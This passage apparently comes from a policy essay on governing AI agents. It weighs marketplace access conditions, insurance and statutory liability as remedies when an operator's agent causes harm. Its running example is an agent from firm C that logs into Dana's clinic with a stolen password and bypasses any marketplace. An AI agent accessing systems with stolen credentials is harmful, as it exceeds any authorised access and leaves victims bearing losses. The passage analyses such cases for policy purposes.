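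Conditions of access come closest to Hume's foreigner, provided that people can read them beforehand and have somewhere else to go. A marketplace could admit only agents with a registered owner, and it could act much faster than a legislature. It would have to recognize when a visitor is an agent, which Amazon found difficult with Perplexity's assistant. The marketplace would also write the terms, which can worsen the problem of the protocol's author. Senator Warner's draft partly addresses this by making large platforms admit users' registered agents. None of this would have stopped C's agent, which reached the clinic without passing through a marketplace. Dana could set conditions at her own login page, such as a second proof of identity, but then she would bear the burden of keeping agents out.

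Insurance needs the least agreement from outsiders. An insurer is a kind of surety, and Dana can benefit from the insurer's promise to firm C without signing anything. The insurer can also demand tests and limits on access before it sells a policy. But a liability policy is no use to Dana until a statute or a court makes firm C responsible. Careless firms may also be the least likely to buy insurance unless they are required to.

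A legislature could make business operators liable and require them to carry insurance, and platforms could then refuse agents without a valid policy. These measures would affect firm C if it worked in Dana's country or wanted customers there. If an uninsured operator abroad sent its agent directly to the clinic with a stolen password, Dana would probably bear the loss herself.
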